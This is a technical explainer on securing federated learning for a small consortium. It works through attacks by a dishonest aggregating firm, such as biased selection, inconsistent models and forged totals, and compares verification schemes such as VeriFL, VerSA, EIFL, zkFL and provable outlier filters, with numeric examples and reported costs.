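**Several servers.** In *RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025), each participant sends a masked message to the main server and to each of several intermediate servers, which could belong to cloud providers. Each intermediate server signs a list of the participants whose messages it received, and the participants whose updates count can compare the lists. If D is on every list except A's, C can ask A why.

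But the final list contains only participants on every server's list, so any one server can exclude D. The servers also send the lists only to participants on the final one, so D would have to hear about its exclusion from C. A consortium that adopts this design should send the lists to everyone and let D deliver the missing message through another server. The design also requires more communication, because each participant uploads a full-sized masked message to every server.

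### Projects that select participants for each round

All four firms can train in every round, so A does not need to select participants. *Lotto* notes that even projects with hundreds of participants can do without selection. Larger projects usually select some of their members for each round, and smaller ones may do so to save computing time.

*Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* calls the abuse of this choice the biased selection attack, and describes two versions that reveal a victim's update despite secure aggregation. In the first, the server selects one honest participant and otherwise only accomplices, as described earlier. In the second, which needs no accomplices, the server selects B, C and D in one round and only B and C in the next, with the same starting model. The difference between the two totals reveals D's update, as it would if D left the project.

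The paper tested the second version on CIFAR-10 images with 50 participants, six of whom trained in each round. After 100 rounds, the server used the difference between two totals to guess whether particular images were in the victim's training data. Its guesses were right 74% of the time on average and 92% of the time for one of the ten classes, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A can also use this power to favour its own group. Suppose that 40 hospitals train a model, with eight taking part in each round, and that ten of the 40 belong to A's group. A fair draw would pick two of those ten on average. If A makes the selection, it can fill all eight places from its group.

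**Self-selection in Lotto.** In *Lotto*, the participants draw lots themselves, using a verifiable random function. This is a calculation that turns a participant's secret key and the round number into a random-looking number, with a proof that anyone can check against its public key. The steps are:

1. The server announces the round number, the size of the whole group and the number of places.
2. Each participant calculates its number and comes forward only if the number is low enough. With 40 hospitals and eight places, each would qualify with a probability of 26%, which is 30% more than it needs to be, so that a round rarely has too few candidates.
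3. The server removes surplus candidates at random and sends the rest the final list with everyone's proofs.
4. The selected participants check the proofs, sign the list they received, and stop if any two lists differ.

B can't falsely claim to have won, because its key allows only one number per round. The server could double everyone's chances by announcing that the group has only 20 members, which would give the server more honest candidates to discard. Participants therefore refuse to continue if the announced size is below an agreed minimum.

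In step 3, a dishonest server can still choose to discard only honest candidates. On average, this raises its accomplices' share of the places by at most 30%, which would give A's camp at most 2.6 of the eight places instead of two. A much larger share is very unlikely in a large group. If 1,000 of 200,000 phones collude and 200 phones train in a round, the chance that more than 5% of the selected phones are accomplices is about 1.3 in ten million. The guarantee is weaker for a small group such as the 40 hospitals, where the formula in *Lotto* gives a chance of up to 9% per round that A's camp gets a majority of the places, compared with 1.5% in a fair draw.

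Lotto was designed to protect privacy, and it leaves two further gaps that matter more for favouritism. Whenever there are more than eight candidates, A could discard D as surplus, so D might never train even though A's friends gain few extra places. A could also abandon rounds whose draw it disliked and announce the next number. The firms should log every draw, including abandoned ones, and use a public random number to choose which candidates are surplus.

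*Lotto* also covers projects that prefer participants who are fast or have useful data. The server first removes the worst performers, then the rest draw lots. The server can use the first step to remove honest participants. For example, A could exclude D on the pretext that D is too slow. If 5% of the group are dishonest and the server removes 75% of the group, all of them honest, the dishonest share rises to 20%.

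The scheme depends on a key registry that the server doesn't control. The registry itself creates the keys for the draw, so that nobody can try out thousands of keys to find one that gives a favorable result. In tests with up to 700 participants, a tenth of whom trained in each round, rounds took at most 10% longer at the server. The selected participants spent up to 40% more time, but mostly in parallel with the server's work. Network traffic grew by less than 1%.

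**Randomness from a blockchain.** *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* also uses verifiable random functions, but takes their input from the blocks a public blockchain produced during the previous round, which nobody can predict far in advance. A participant whose function outputs a low enough number sends its proof to the server, and the server records a hash of the list of selected participants on the blockchain.

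In this protocol, a winner that receives no confirmation sends its proof directly to the blockchain, whose rules force the server to include it. All honest participants therefore have almost the same chance of being selected, so A couldn't keep D out as it could with Lotto. Block numbers also serve as a clock that A doesn't control, which avoids arguments about the deadline.

The security proof assumes that the blockchain uses proof of work, where computers compete to add blocks, and that honest operators hold most of the computing power. The cost estimates are for public blockchains such as Avalanche and Solana, which don't use proof of work, so the protocol would need a separate proof for these.

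The overhead is small if nobody complains. With a million participants, 1% of whom trained in each round, the server took 7.5 seconds to set up the register once and 5.8 seconds per round to check the proofs. Each participant took 0.03 seconds per round. Over 1,000 rounds, the blockchain fees came to about 57 million gas, the unit in which many blockchains charge for computation. But if 1% of the winners had to complain, the server alone would use another 4.7 billion gas.

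A small consortium can create its own random numbers with commitments. Suppose four firms, A, B, C and D, numbered 0 to 3, take turns running the server and want to draw who will run it in the last round. Each firm commits to a number from 0 to 3, then all of them open their commitments. If the numbers are 3, 1, 2 and 0, they add up to 6, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the draw picks C. The result is random if at least one honest firm chooses its number at random. The last firm to open could refuse because it dislikes the result, so the rules should exclude from the draw any firm that refuses.

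### Giving everyone the same starting model

The firms can fix all their inputs and still get a biased average if A gives them different models to train. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) identified this problem as a threat to privacy. In its attack, the server sends every participant except the victim a model whose parameters make that participant's update zero. The sum of the updates is then the victim's update, regardless of the number of participants or the strength of the masking.

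Participants can easily notice an all-zero update. In a subtler version, Pasquini and colleagues changed the models so that the updates revealed, through just two parameters, whether a particular image was in the victim's training data. This worked with about 99% accuracy for batches of up to 128 images.

A could use the same trick to bias the average. The parameter stands at 3.0, and training on C's and D's data would lower it by 1, to 2.0. If A sends C and D a model in which the parameter is already 2.0, training leaves it unchanged and both updates are 0. The average is then (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.0, the same as if A had left out D. C and D have committed to their real updates, and the weights and the sum are correct. They have no reason to be suspicious, because the model they received fits their data well.

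Pasquini and colleagues propose two main remedies. In the first, the participants sign fingerprints of the model they received and compare them, as in step 3 of the procedure above. This adds a round of communication, which is inconvenient when the participants are phones but hardly matters for four firms.

The second remedy builds the comparison into the masks. Each pair of participants derives its mask for the round from a shared secret and the model it received. Ma and colleagues do this by adding a hash of the model to the number used to generate each mask. If B, C and D have the same model, their masks cancel as usual. If C has a different model and gets masks of 52 and 91 where B and D use 37 and 14, the masks don't cancel.

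| Firm | Update | Masks | Number sent to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | +2 | +37 +58 | 97 |
| C | −1 | −52 +91 | 38 |
| D | −1 | −58 −14 | −73 |
| Sum | 0 | 62 | 62 |

A gets 62 instead of 0 and can't work out any firm's update from this number. The method needs no extra messages and almost no extra computation. But it doesn't show who received the wrong model, and A could blame C for the failure, so the firms should also log the fingerprints.

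Neither remedy works if A sends all the honest firms the same false model. If C and D both receive 2.0, their fingerprints match. A and B can log the same fingerprint, and B can use the matching masks, while both secretly train on the real model with 3.0. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that a server can still send a malicious model to everyone.

The four firms can avoid this by not accepting models from A. They generate the starting model together from a random number, as in Zhou's scheme, and after each round every firm adds the logged average to its own copy. C would then know that the parameter should be 3.0 and would reject 2.0. If the log stores the averages as whole numbers, the additions are exact and the fingerprints match on every machine. The method requires every participant to have a complete record of the rounds, which is easy for four firms but impractical for phones that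 take part only once.

Sultan and colleagues offer an alternative for participants that rely on the server's copy. The main server calculates a short code from the new model and sends it to the intermediate servers, which pass it on to the participants. Each participant checks the code against its own copy and stops training if the codes from different servers disagree. The method works if at least one intermediate server and two participants are honest.

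All these checks assume that everyone trains the same version of the model at the same time. In asynchronous training, participants start from different versions on purpose, so that fast ones don't have to wait for slow ones. Pasquini and colleagues describe efficiently preventing inconsistent models in this setting as an open problem.

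## Checking that the sum was computed correctly

Once the four firms have fixed the rule, the list of participants and their updates, firm A adds up the updates. If the updates are masked, C and D can't repeat the addition, so they need a way to check A's total without seeing the individual updates.

Researchers call this check verifiable aggregation. Most designs attach a short tag to each update, as Zhou's two-server scheme does, and compare the combined tags with the announced total.

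### A hash that follows the addition

A hash is homomorphic if combining the hashes of several numbers gives the hash of their sum. One that is small enough to calculate by hand is

$$H(x) = 5^x \bmod 23$$

where "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23. Multiplying two powers of 5 adds their exponents, so $H(x) \times H(y)$ has the same remainder as $H(x+y)$. The hash of −1 is 14, because $5 \times 14 = 70$ leaves a remainder of 1.

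| Firm | Update | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 2 |
| B | +2 | 2 |
| C | −1 | 14 |
| D | −1 | 14 |
| Total | 2 | 2 × 2 × 14 × 14 = 784, remainder 2 |

If A announces the true total of 2, C calculates $H(2) = 25 \bmod 23 = 2$, which matches the product of the four hashes. If A instead announces 4 to raise the average from 0.5 to 1.0, C gets $H(4) = 625 \bmod 23 = 4$, and the check fails.

The result of the check depends on which hashes C multiplies. If A claims that D dropped out and announces a total of 3, C multiplies only the other three hashes, $2 \times 2 \times 14 = 56$, which leaves a remainder of 10. $H(3)$ is also 10, so the check passes, since 3 is the correct sum of those three updates. C can tell that D is missing only from the signed list of participants described in the previous section.

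In *SoK*, a survey of verifiable federated learning between organisations, Korneev and Ramon (2024) distinguish three ways to falsify a sum: omitting an update, replacing one, or inserting one. They found that some published protocols cover only some of these. The hash check covers all three if every firm uses the same complete list.

Real schemes need much larger numbers. The toy hash has only 22 possible values, so A could announce 24 instead of 2 and pass. VeriFL, one of the schemes below, uses an elliptic curve on which finding such a collision is infeasible. To cover a whole model, it uses one base number for each of the $d$ parameters:

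$$H(x_1, \dots, x_d) = g_1^{x_1} \times g_2^{x_2} \times \dots \times g_d^{x_d}$$

The result is a single short hash, however large the model is. The check is secure only if nobody knows how the bases are related. For example, if $g_1$ is 5 and $g_2$ is 10, then $g_2$ is the remainder of $5^3$, so A can change a true total of (2, 1) to (5, 0) and the hash will still be 20. The firms should derive the bases from an agreed public text, as they do for the two points in a Pedersen commitment.

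### Why the hashes need randomness

The same update always has the same hash. If C publishes the hash 14, A can hash −3, −2, −1 and so on until it gets 14, and then it knows C's update. Nobody could guess millions of parameters this way. But if C trained only the last few parameters and left the rest unchanged, A might be able to test every plausible combination.

This was the flaw in the original VeriFL, which Xiaojie Guo and colleagues published in 2021. The scheme hid the hashes during aggregation but had to reveal them for the check. In *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"*, Guo (2022) explains that they found the error in the security proof in May 2022, with another researcher's help.

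Verification can leak the participants' models. *VerSA* (Hahn, Kim and colleagues, 2023) attacked the verification method of earlier work and recovered 98% of the participants' encrypted models within 21 hours.

One remedy is a Pedersen commitment, which is a homomorphic hash with a random number mixed in. Guo's remedy is to hash the masked updates instead of the real ones. In this example, each firm adds the masks it shares with the other firms, which cancel in the total, and a private mask of its own:

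| Firm | Update | Shared masks | Private mask | Masked update | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +3 | +1 | 6 | 8 |
| B | +2 | −4 | +3 | 1 | 5 |
| C | −1 | +6 | +3 | 8 | 16 |
| D | −1 | −5 | +4 | −2 | 12 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 11 | 13 | remainder of product: 21 |

The repaired protocol has this order:

1. Each firm publishes commitments to the secrets behind its masks.
2. Each firm sends A its masked update and a signed hash of it.
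3. A returns the masked total, 13, and all the signed hashes.
4. The firms sign the list of hashes and commitments they received, and stop if their lists differ.
5. They reveal the private masks, check them against the commitments, and subtract 11 from 13 to get 2.

C can now check that $H(13)$ is 21. If A had announced 15, the hash would have been 19. The hashes reveal nothing about the updates because the shared masks remain secret. Even when C's private mask of 3 becomes known, the others see only 8 − 3 = 5, not −1.

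VeriFL adds little traffic, since each participant's extra messages don't grow with the model, but it needs elliptic-curve calculations for every parameter. Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, timed verification in five designs, and VeriFL's took the longest.

To save time, VeriFL can check several rounds at once. Suppose the true totals of two rounds are 2 and 3, with hashes 2 and 10. C picks two random numbers, 4 and 3, and combines the totals into $4 \times 2 + 3 \times 3 = 17$. $H(17)$ and the remainder of $2^4 \times 10^3$ are both 15, so the check passes. If C only added the totals, A could announce 4 and 1, which also add up to 5. With the random numbers, these false totals give 19, whose hash is 7 instead of 15.

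Batching delays detection, and A has the most to gain in the last round, so the firms should check that round separately before anyone uses the model. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) describes a successor, LightVeriFL, that also checks in batches and recovers in one step the hashes of participants that drop out.

### Secrets that every participant knows

VerifyNet, which Xu and colleagues published in 2020, was the first scheme for verifiable aggregation. According to Korneev and Ramon, each participant sends five additional values with its update. The server adds these up too and returns the sums, and the participants use a homomorphic hash to compare them with the total of the updates. Zhou criticises VerifyNet for heavy traffic and slow verification.

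It was also less secure than it appeared. *Enhanced Security Verifiable Secure Aggregation Scheme in Federated Learning* identifies two weaknesses and confirms both experimentally. One is low tolerance for collusion, because a server that obtains the participants' shared keys can forge data.

The server can also combine data from earlier rounds. To see why this works in a simplified version, suppose the participants share the secret numbers 7 and 3, and the tag for a model with two parameters is 7 times the first parameter plus 3 times the second.

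| | Total | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | (20, 10) | 170 |
| Round 2 | (10, 20) | 130 |
| Difference | (10, −10) | 40 |
| Round 3, true | (20, 0) | 140 |
| Round 3, forged | (30, −10) | 180 |

A adds the difference between the first two rounds to the true result of the third. The forged tag is correct, since $7 \times 30 - 3 \times 10 = 180$, although A never learned the 7 or the 3.

The repaired VerifyNet generates the hash key and the verification data with fresh randomness. With 500 participants and 5,000 values each, this adds 0.6% to VerifyNet's computation and 3.5% to its communication. Zhou's scheme from the section on several servers avoids the problem by generating new secret numbers in every round. *NFSA* (2026) puts the round number into the tag, which also stops A from returning an old total with its old tag.

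Hahn and colleagues designed VerSA to have much lower overhead than VerifyNet. All participants derive the same secret random vectors from shared keys, and each uses them to compute a second, disguised version of its update. The server adds up both versions, and if the two totals don't correspond, the server has cheated. The check needs only a pseudorandom generator (a function that expands a short key into a long list of random-looking numbers) and no trusted setup. Korneev and Ramon note that its overhead is orders of magnitude lower than VerifyNet's, although each participant must still upload a second message as large as its update.

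VerSA works only if the server doesn't learn the secret vectors. *λ-SecAgg* (2023), which borrows the method, explicitly assumes that the server and the users don't collude. If B gives A the vectors, A can change both totals consistently, as it could if it knew the secret number 7 in Zhou's scheme. Zhou also mentions other known issues in the protocol.

### A check without a secret

Liao and colleagues remove the shared secret. In their protocol, EIFL, the participants choose the random numbers only after the server has published its result, and they derive them from that result:

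1. A publishes the masked total, for example 13.
2. Each firm hashes 13 and uses the hash to generate a random number for every parameter. With one parameter, suppose that this number is 7.
3. Each firm multiplies its update by 7 and shares the product in masked form. The products are 14, 14, −7 and −7, which add up to 14.
4. The firms remove the masks from the total, get 2, and check that $7 \times 2 = 14$.

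If A publishes 15 instead of 13, the hash is different and the random number might be 9. The firms' products then add up to $9 \times 2 = 18$, but the unmasked total is 4, so they should add up to $9 \times 4 = 36$.

With 20 participants and 100,000 parameters, the check took each participant only about 0.12 seconds and added 1.6 KB to roughly 600 KB of traffic. If a participant drops out between steps 1 and 3, the server has to resend that participant's full masked update to the others.

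The numbers in the check need to be large, however. A false total passes as soon as a single equation holds, so a forger would not have to search through all possible vectors, contrary to what Liao and colleagues argue. A can also test candidates on its own computer because the method is public. If the firms calculated the check with 32-bit numbers, A would need about four billion attempts, which is feasible. A 128-bit range would make the search infeasible. Zhou's scheme can use 32-bit numbers because its key is secret, so a server cannot test its guesses in advance.

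EIFL also hides the finished model from the server. This is useful if a neutral company runs the server, but not if A does, because A receives the model as a participant.

### Authenticators with separate keys

Bottoni and colleagues (2025) give each participant its own key. Their protocol combines ordinary masking with homomorphic authenticators, a type of signature that the server can add up to get a valid signature for the sum of the participants' updates.

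Before the project starts, a trusted party generates the public parameters and can then go offline. Each firm creates a secret key and publishes the matching verification key where everyone can read it. A round then works as follows:

1. Each firm arranges its update as a table, for example ten columns of 100,000 values for a model with a million parameters.
2. It masks every value and computes one authenticator for each column of the unmasked table.
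3. A adds up the masked updates, so that the masks cancel, and combines the authenticators column by column.
4. A sends back the total and the combined authenticators.
5. Each firm checks every column against the verification keys of all the participants. If all the checks succeed, it divides the total by the number of participants. Otherwise it rejects the result.

A can't add anything to the total without a signature from one of the listed keys. It can't replace the list either, because the firms published the keys in advance.

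With a million parameters, a firm needs 2.8 seconds to compute its authenticators and about 10 milliseconds to check the result. Each authenticator is 0.28 KB, so ten columns add 2.8 KB to the upload. Combining the authenticators of 100 participants takes the server about 2 milliseconds. If the time to compute authenticators grows in proportion to model size, 20 million parameters would take just under a minute.

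The firms have to round their updates to a fixed number of decimal places because the authenticators work on whole numbers. In the tests, rounding to four places caused no loss of accuracy. Rounding to two cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79% to 10%, so keeping too few places can ruin the model even if no one cheats.

This protocol suits a small consortium well, but the firms would need to settle three details:

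- **The trusted party.** If A generated the public parameters, it might keep secret information that helps it to forge authenticators, like the hidden relation between 5 and 10 in the earlier example. The firms should hire an outsider for this step.
- **Replays.** The description of the authenticators is simplified and doesn't mention a round number. Without one, A could answer round 41 with the total and authenticators of round 40 if it preferred that result.
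- **Weights.** The protocol calculates an average with equal weights. For other weights, each firm would have to multiply its update by its weight before signing.

### Paillier encryption

Some schemes encrypt the updates instead of masking them. The Paillier system encrypts a number $m$ as

$$c = g^m r^n \bmod n^2$$

where $g$ and $n$ are public and $r$ is a new random number each time. Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the exponents of $g$, so the product is an encryption of the sum. The server can therefore add up the updates without being able to read them. The random number $r$ also prevents the guessing attack on plain hashes.

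FOVA, the 2026 protocol by Zhu and colleagues, builds its verification into this kind of encryption. Each participant sends a single message per round and doesn't have to come back online to help remove masks. Participants can check that the total is authentic even if the server deviates from the protocol. FOVA also hides the total from the server, because recent research shows that a malicious server can sometimes reconstruct training data from the total alone.

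Zhu and colleagues implemented FOVA in an industrial federated learning system, where it ran up to 1,000 times faster than the most similar earlier protocols. FOVA needs few changes to systems that already use Paillier encryption, as many consortia's systems would if they had chosen encryption over masking.

Before adopting a Paillier scheme, a consortium should find out who holds the decryption key. *PriVeriFL* (Wang, Polato and colleagues, 2024) presents two versions of a scheme that combines Paillier encryption with homomorphic hashes and signatures. In version A, all participants share one key pair. If participant B gives participant A the key, A can read the individual updates of C and D. This is worse than with masking, where A and B together would learn only the sum of C's and D's updates.

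Version B splits the key so that at least $t$ participants have to cooperate to decrypt anything, and up to $t - 1$ of them can collude with the server without exposing anyone's update. With four firms, $t$ must be at least 3 to protect C and D from A and B. But then C and D can't decrypt the result without help from A or B, so A and B can stop the project together.

Paillier encryption is normally slow and produces large messages. Compared with a classic Paillier scheme, Version A needs only 1.65% of the traffic and 0.88% of the encryption and decryption time. It packs many values together and encrypts only those digits of each parameter that leaked information in its authors' tests. The unencrypted digits are a risk if someone finds a better attack.

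### A zero-knowledge proof for every round

In zkFL, the server has to prove that it added up correctly. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *zkFL*, use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each participant sends the server its unmasked update, a Pedersen commitment to it, the random number that opens the commitment, and a signature on the commitment. The server returns the total, a commitment to the total, and a proof of three facts:

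- It knows the updates inside the commitments.
- The total is the sum of these updates.
- Each commitment has a valid signature from its participant.

The proof refers to a particular list of commitments, so C also needs its own copy of that list to check that D's commitment is on it.

The proofs hide the updates from outsiders, but A sees all of them, so the firms still have to commit first and open later.

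The method is also slow. For ResNet50, an image-recognition network with 23.5 million parameters, generating the proof took 55 minutes on a graphics card from 2018, and verification took about half as long. Proving and verifying 500 rounds would take about four weeks, excluding training and commitments. For ResNet34, with 21.3 million parameters, each participant needed 25 to 45 minutes to compute its commitments. Uploads grew from about 500 MB to 1 GB, though the proof was only 628 KB.

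In another version of zkFL, the computers that run a public blockchain check the proof, and participants look up the result. They don't have to verify the proof, but they must wait about 15 minutes for Ethereum to confirm the result or an hour for Bitcoin. The four firms have enough computing power to verify the proofs themselves.

The firms don't need such a proof for a plain sum. They can combine the four Pedersen commitments themselves, as the previous section described, and check that the result opens to the announced total. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when the rule is more complicated than a sum, for example if it includes a filter. Korneev and Ramon point out that these proofs can cover arbitrary calculations, which hashes can't. Some proof systems need a secret setup. In many modern ones, a single honest party in the setup is enough to keep it secure, so all four firms should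 take part.

### What the operator can forge with a partner's help

Korneev and Ramon's comparison includes 15 schemes that use a server or a blockchain. They mark none of these as able to withstand a server that colludes with a participant to get around the check. For nine of the schemes they made this judgement themselves, because the original papers didn't discuss such collusion. Zhou considers verification infeasible in this situation, as do Liao and colleagues. But Guo proves that the repaired VeriFL remains secure against a server that controls some of the participants.

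These claims are compatible. No check of the sum can stop B from submitting a false update, and Guo says the repaired protocol doesn't either. But a good check limits the damage to B's own contribution and makes B choose that contribution before learning the others' total.

The difference matters if the firms also limit the size of updates. Suppose that no update may exceed 3. B can then send at most 3 instead of 2, which raises the total from 2 to 3 and the average from 0.5 to 0.75. But if the check relies on a shared secret, B can give the secret to A, and A can announce a total of 4.4 and an average of 1.1. The limit doesn't prevent this, because the forged total isn't computed from the updates.

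| Scheme | Secret behind the check | What A can do with B's help | Reported cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyNet, original | Keys shared by all participants | Forge the total | Traffic grows with the model |
| VerSA | Vectors shared by all participants | Forge the total | A second upload the size of the update |
| EIFL | None | Shift the total by falsifying B's product | 0.12 s and 1.6 KB for 100,000 parameters |
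| VeriFL, repaired | None | Choose B's update, but only in advance | A short hash per participant, but slow to verify |
| Authenticators | A separate key for each participant | Replace B's update once A knows the total | 2.8 s and 2.8 KB for 1 million parameters |
| zkFL | A separate key for each participant | Choose B's update after seeing the others | 82 minutes and 500 MB for 23.5 million parameters |

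Guo's proof requires the same minimum number of firms to respond as masking does. If two of the four firms are dishonest, all four have to respond, so any firm can stop the round by not responding.

For the authenticators and zkFL, the firms can close the gap by committing to their inputs first. With the authenticators, each firm would log a fingerprint of its masked message before A receives any messages. If B later signed a different update, the announced total would not match the sum of the logged messages, and an auditor could show this.

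Four firms can also check the sum without special cryptography. If each firm logs the fingerprint and then sends its masked message to all the others, C can add up the messages itself. The masks cancel, and C learns only the total, which it would have received anyway. With 20 million parameters at four bytes each, C downloads three messages of about 80 MB per round instead of one total of that size. Over 500 rounds, the three messages come to only 120 GB. With 100 organisations, each would have to download almost 8 GB per round, and a short hash or authenticator would be a better choice.

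This simple method works best if a round needs all four firms, as in MELLODDY. Otherwise, the firms also have to exchange the information needed to remove a missing firm's masks.

A simple method is also less likely to contain a hidden error. Researchers have found weaknesses in VerifyNet, VerSA and the original VeriFL, and Zhou reports that others have broken VOSA. A published security proof is a good sign, but the original VeriFL had one and was still flawed. A consortium should therefore prefer a scheme that other researchers have examined for some years, and use its latest version.

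### When the check fails

Any firm that checks the total can warn the others if it is wrong. Verification is optional in the protocol of Bottoni and colleagues, but it takes 10 milliseconds, so every firm should do it in every round. Each firm checks the copy it received, so A can't send a false total to C and D and the true one to B undetected.

A failed check shows that something is wrong but not who caused it. B could sabotage the round by sending an authenticator that doesn't match its masked update. Everyone's check would then fail, and the other firms would suspect A, even if A had added correctly. A can't detect the mismatch because the authenticator is computed from the unmasked update, which A can't see. In the repaired VeriFL, the hash is computed from the masked update, so an honest A can check each message when it arrives and reject B's.

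To find the cause, the firms can compare the logged messages and recalculate the total from them. As in any repeated round, they should reuse those messages rather than send new updates. If the recalculated total passes the check, A made an error or cheated.

C also needs evidence that convinces an outsider. A should sign every total it announces, and the firms should sign their hashes. If A signs a total of 4 but the signed hashes multiply to the hash of 2, an auditor can see the contradiction without trusting C. With VerSA, the auditor would first need the secret vectors, and any firm that knew them could have made up values that match or don't match.

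Korneev and Ramon assume that organisations in such projects care about their reputation and cheat only if the others can't detect it. If so, a reliable check of the sum will almost never catch A cheating, because A will cheat in a different way.

### What a correct sum does not prove

The total 4 failed the first check in this section, but it passes in each of the following cases because it is the correct sum of what the firms submitted.

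| What happened | Submitted values | Product of the hashes | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B sends +4 instead of +2 | 2, 4, −1, −1 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| A claims twice as much data as it has | 4, 2, −1, −1 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| A filter excludes C and D | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |

In the second case, A multiplies its update by a weight of 2, and the firms divide the total by 5 instead of 4. $H(4)$ is always 4, so C's check succeeds even though the average is up to four times the honest value.

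## Checking the weights and the exclusion of outliers

A correct sum doesn't show whether firm A filtered the updates honestly, so C and D also need to check how A decided which updates to include and how much weight to give each. This is harder than checking the sum because those decisions depend on comparisons between the updates.

### Why projects exclude unusual updates

Filters protect against poisoning, in which a participant sends an update designed to damage the shared model or plant a backdoor. Plain averaging does not prevent this. If B sends 44 instead of +2, the average rises from 0.5 to 11. A participant with a software error or mislabelled data can cause similar damage by accident.

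Researchers call participants that may send anything "Byzantine", and rules that limit the damage "Byzantine-robust". Three common rules are:

- **Median.** For each parameter, the server takes the middle value of all the updates, or the mean of the two middle values.
- **Krum.** The server measures the distance between every pair of updates and adopts the one closest to its nearest neighbours.
- **Cosine-similarity filtering.** The server compares the direction of each update with a reference and excludes updates that point elsewhere.

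The table applies these rules to the four firms. For cosine filtering, it uses FLTrust with a reference of +2, which A computed from its own data.

| Rule | Result with the honest updates | Result if B sends 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 11 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Krum, allowing for one attacker | +2 or −1 | −1 |
| FLTrust with A's reference | +2 | +2 |

A's and B's honest updates are identical, and so are C's and D's, so all four tie for the best possible Krum score. Whoever writes the tie-break rule therefore chooses between +2 and −1. FLTrust shortens every accepted update to the length of the reference, so B gains nothing by sending 44.

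All three rules stop B's attack, so A could defend any of them as a security measure. But their results differ widely when nobody attacks, so A can use security as a pretext for proposing the rule that suits it. A can also apply an agreed filter dishonestly. *PRoVeFL* describes a server that colludes with some participants and preferentially accepts their manipulated updates.

C and D would struggle to dispute A's decisions, because malicious updates become harder to distinguish from honest ones when participants' data differ (*ProDiGy*, 2025).

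### Why the median and Krum are costly to prove

A zero-knowledge proof of a comparison must not reveal which number was larger, or at which digit the two numbers first differed. The prover therefore has to process every digit in every comparison.

The median needs a separate sort for each parameter. Sorting four firms' values takes up to five comparisons, so a model with 20 million parameters takes up to 100 million comparisons per round. Krum makes few comparisons, but it calculates a distance over all the parameters for every pair of participants. The number of pairs rises from six with four firms to 4,950 with 100 participants.

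Cosine filtering against a single reference takes much less computation to prove, because it consists mostly of multiplications and additions, followed by one threshold decision per participant. Lesaignoux and colleagues chose it for their end-to-end protocol for this reason.

### Proving the whole filter

This filter compares directions, so an example needs at least two parameters. Suppose that A, B and C each send (1, 0), while D sends (0, 1) because it has different customers. The agreed threshold is 0.7. A round then works as follows:

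1. **Commitments.** Each firm divides its update by the update's length, so that the scaled update has length 1. It logs commitments to the scaled values and to the original length, and gives A the numbers that open them.
2. **Proof of the scores.** A adds up the scaled updates to get the reference, (3, 1). It multiplies each firm's scaled update by the reference, value by value, and adds up the products. The result is 3 for A, B and C, and 1 for D. A proves that these results follow from the commitments.
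3. **Proof of the threshold decisions.** The similarity score is this result divided by the length of the reference, √10. It is 0.95 for A, B and C, and 0.32 for D. Divisions and square roots are awkward to prove, so A instead compares the square of each result with 0.7² × 10 = 4.9. Since 9 is above 4.9 and 1 is below it, the filter accepts three firms and rejects D. A commits to a 1 for each accepted firm and a 0 for each rejected one, and proves that these are correct.
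4. **Proof of the average.** A multiplies each scaled update by its original length and by its 1 or 0, adds up the results and divides by the number of accepted firms. It proves all these steps, including the rounding, and reveals only the average, (1, 0).

Without the filter, the average would have been (0.75, 0.25). Anyone who can read the log can check the proofs against the complete list of commitments.

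An advantage of this protocol over FLTrust is that A has no reference data to choose, because the reference comes from the updates themselves. However, the proofs hide who was rejected, which is a disadvantage for D. Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge that revealing the exclusions would simplify the proofs but expose which participants the filter rejected and when. Four firms that know each other should probably accept that exposure, because D can't contest an exclusion it doesn't know about.

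Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the filter on FEMNIST, Sentiment140 and an artificial dataset with five classes. They ran six poisoning attacks, with 10% to 40% of the participants malicious. The table shows the mean loss of accuracy compared with plain averaging under no attack, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Rule | Mean loss |
|---|---|
| FLAegis, their earlier filter, which is impractical to prove | 0.0182 |
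| The provable filter | 0.0267 |
| Median | 0.0282 |
| Krum | 0.0414 |
| Three other filters | 0.1041 to 0.2187 |

The provable filter was about as good as the median. Its small lead comes entirely from FEMNIST, since the median lost less accuracy on Sentiment140 (0.0213 against 0.0299 for the filter) and on the artificial data (0.0241 against 0.0315). Krum had an advantage because it was given the true number of attackers, which a real consortium would not know.

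The filter made the most mistakes on FEMNIST under the Min-sum attack. With 40% attackers, it classified only about 81% of the participants correctly. The errors include both honest participants that the filter rejected and attackers that it accepted, so this figure doesn't show how often an honest firm would lose its influence.

Lesaignoux and colleagues estimated the computation times below from the number of operations. The last two columns cover an optional input proof, which each participant produces.

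| Participants | Parameters | A's proof | Checking it | Input proof, each participant | Checking all input proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 108 s | 9 s | 16 s | 17 s |
| 100 | 1 million | 147 s | 86 s | 156 s | 168 s |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1,803 s | 842 s | 156 s | 1,682 s |

If the time to produce the input proof grows in proportion to the model's size, a firm would need about 52 minutes per round for 20 million parameters, or 18 days over 500 rounds. A firm can produce the proof later from its logged commitments, so the consortium could require input proofs only for the final rounds and a random sample of earlier ones.

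The input proof matters when the operator, A, colludes with a participant, B. In the basic protocol, A checks that every scaled update has length 1, so it can skip this check for B. Suppose A and B send (1, 0), while C and D send (0, 1). The reference is then (2, 2), all four firms score 0.71, and the average is (0.5, 0.5).

If B instead commits to (4, 0) as its scaled update, the reference becomes (5, 2). C's and D's scores fall to 0.37, so the filter excludes their updates and the average is (2.5, 0). A's proofs are still valid because they assume that B's scaled update has length 1. The input proof requires B to prove this itself, so A can't help B use a longer update.

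However, the input proof doesn't limit the original length. B can commit to the correct direction, (1, 0), with an original length of 4. All four firms pass the filter, and the average becomes (1.25, 0.5). A filter that compares only directions therefore needs a separate limit on length.

### Two designs with two servers

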